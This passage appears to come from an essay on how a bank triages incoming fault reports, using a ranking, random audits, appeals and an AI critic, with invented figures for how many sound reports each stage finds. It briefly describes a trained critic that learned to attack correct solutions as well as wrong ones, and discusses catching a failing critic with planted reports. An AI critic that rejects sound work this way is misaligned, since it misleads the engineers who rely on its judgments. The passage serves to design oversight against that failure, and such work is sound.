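The table assumes that 20 of the top 70 arguments are sound and that one in ten appeals is sound. The second figure is close to the share of appeals that led to publication at the Canadian journal.

| How the engineers choose | Readings | Sound reports found, on average |
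| --- | --- | --- |
| Top of the ranking | 70 | 20 |
| Random, from lower in the ranking | 10 | 0.6 |
| Random, from the critic's rejects | 10 | 0.03 |
| Appeals | 10 | 1 |

The engineers would read about 22 sound reports a day. If they instead used the first section's filter and picked 100 at random from the reports that passed, they would read about four sound ones.

The bank uses the 30 readings in the last three rows to check whether its filter still works. If the next 30 reports in the ranking contained five sound ones, reading those instead would find three more real faults a day. About 0.3% of the reports the critic rejects are sound, so ten random readings a day would find roughly one sound report in 30 working days. If the critic suddenly started rejecting most reports of real faults, the random audit would take weeks to show it, and planted reports would show it much sooner. A bank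 that trusted its tests might reasonably audit less.

The critic is the riskiest part of the arrangement. Wells and colleagues trained one that learned to attack correct solutions as well as incorrect ones. If tests couldn't settle such a critic's objections and it removed 70% of the sound groups instead of 10%, only 14 would reach the ranking, and careful reading afterwards couldn't recover the rest. So the bank should let an objection remove a report only when a test confirms it, and leave the other objections for the engineers to read.

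If sound reports convince the engineers 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, they will accept about 20 of the 22 sound reports and 23 of the 78 unsound ones. More than half of the reports they accept will be wrong, so the bank should try to reproduce each reported fault before anyone changes the software.

Before relying on this, the bank could run the stages on a month of old reports with known outcomes and replace the invented numbers with its own.
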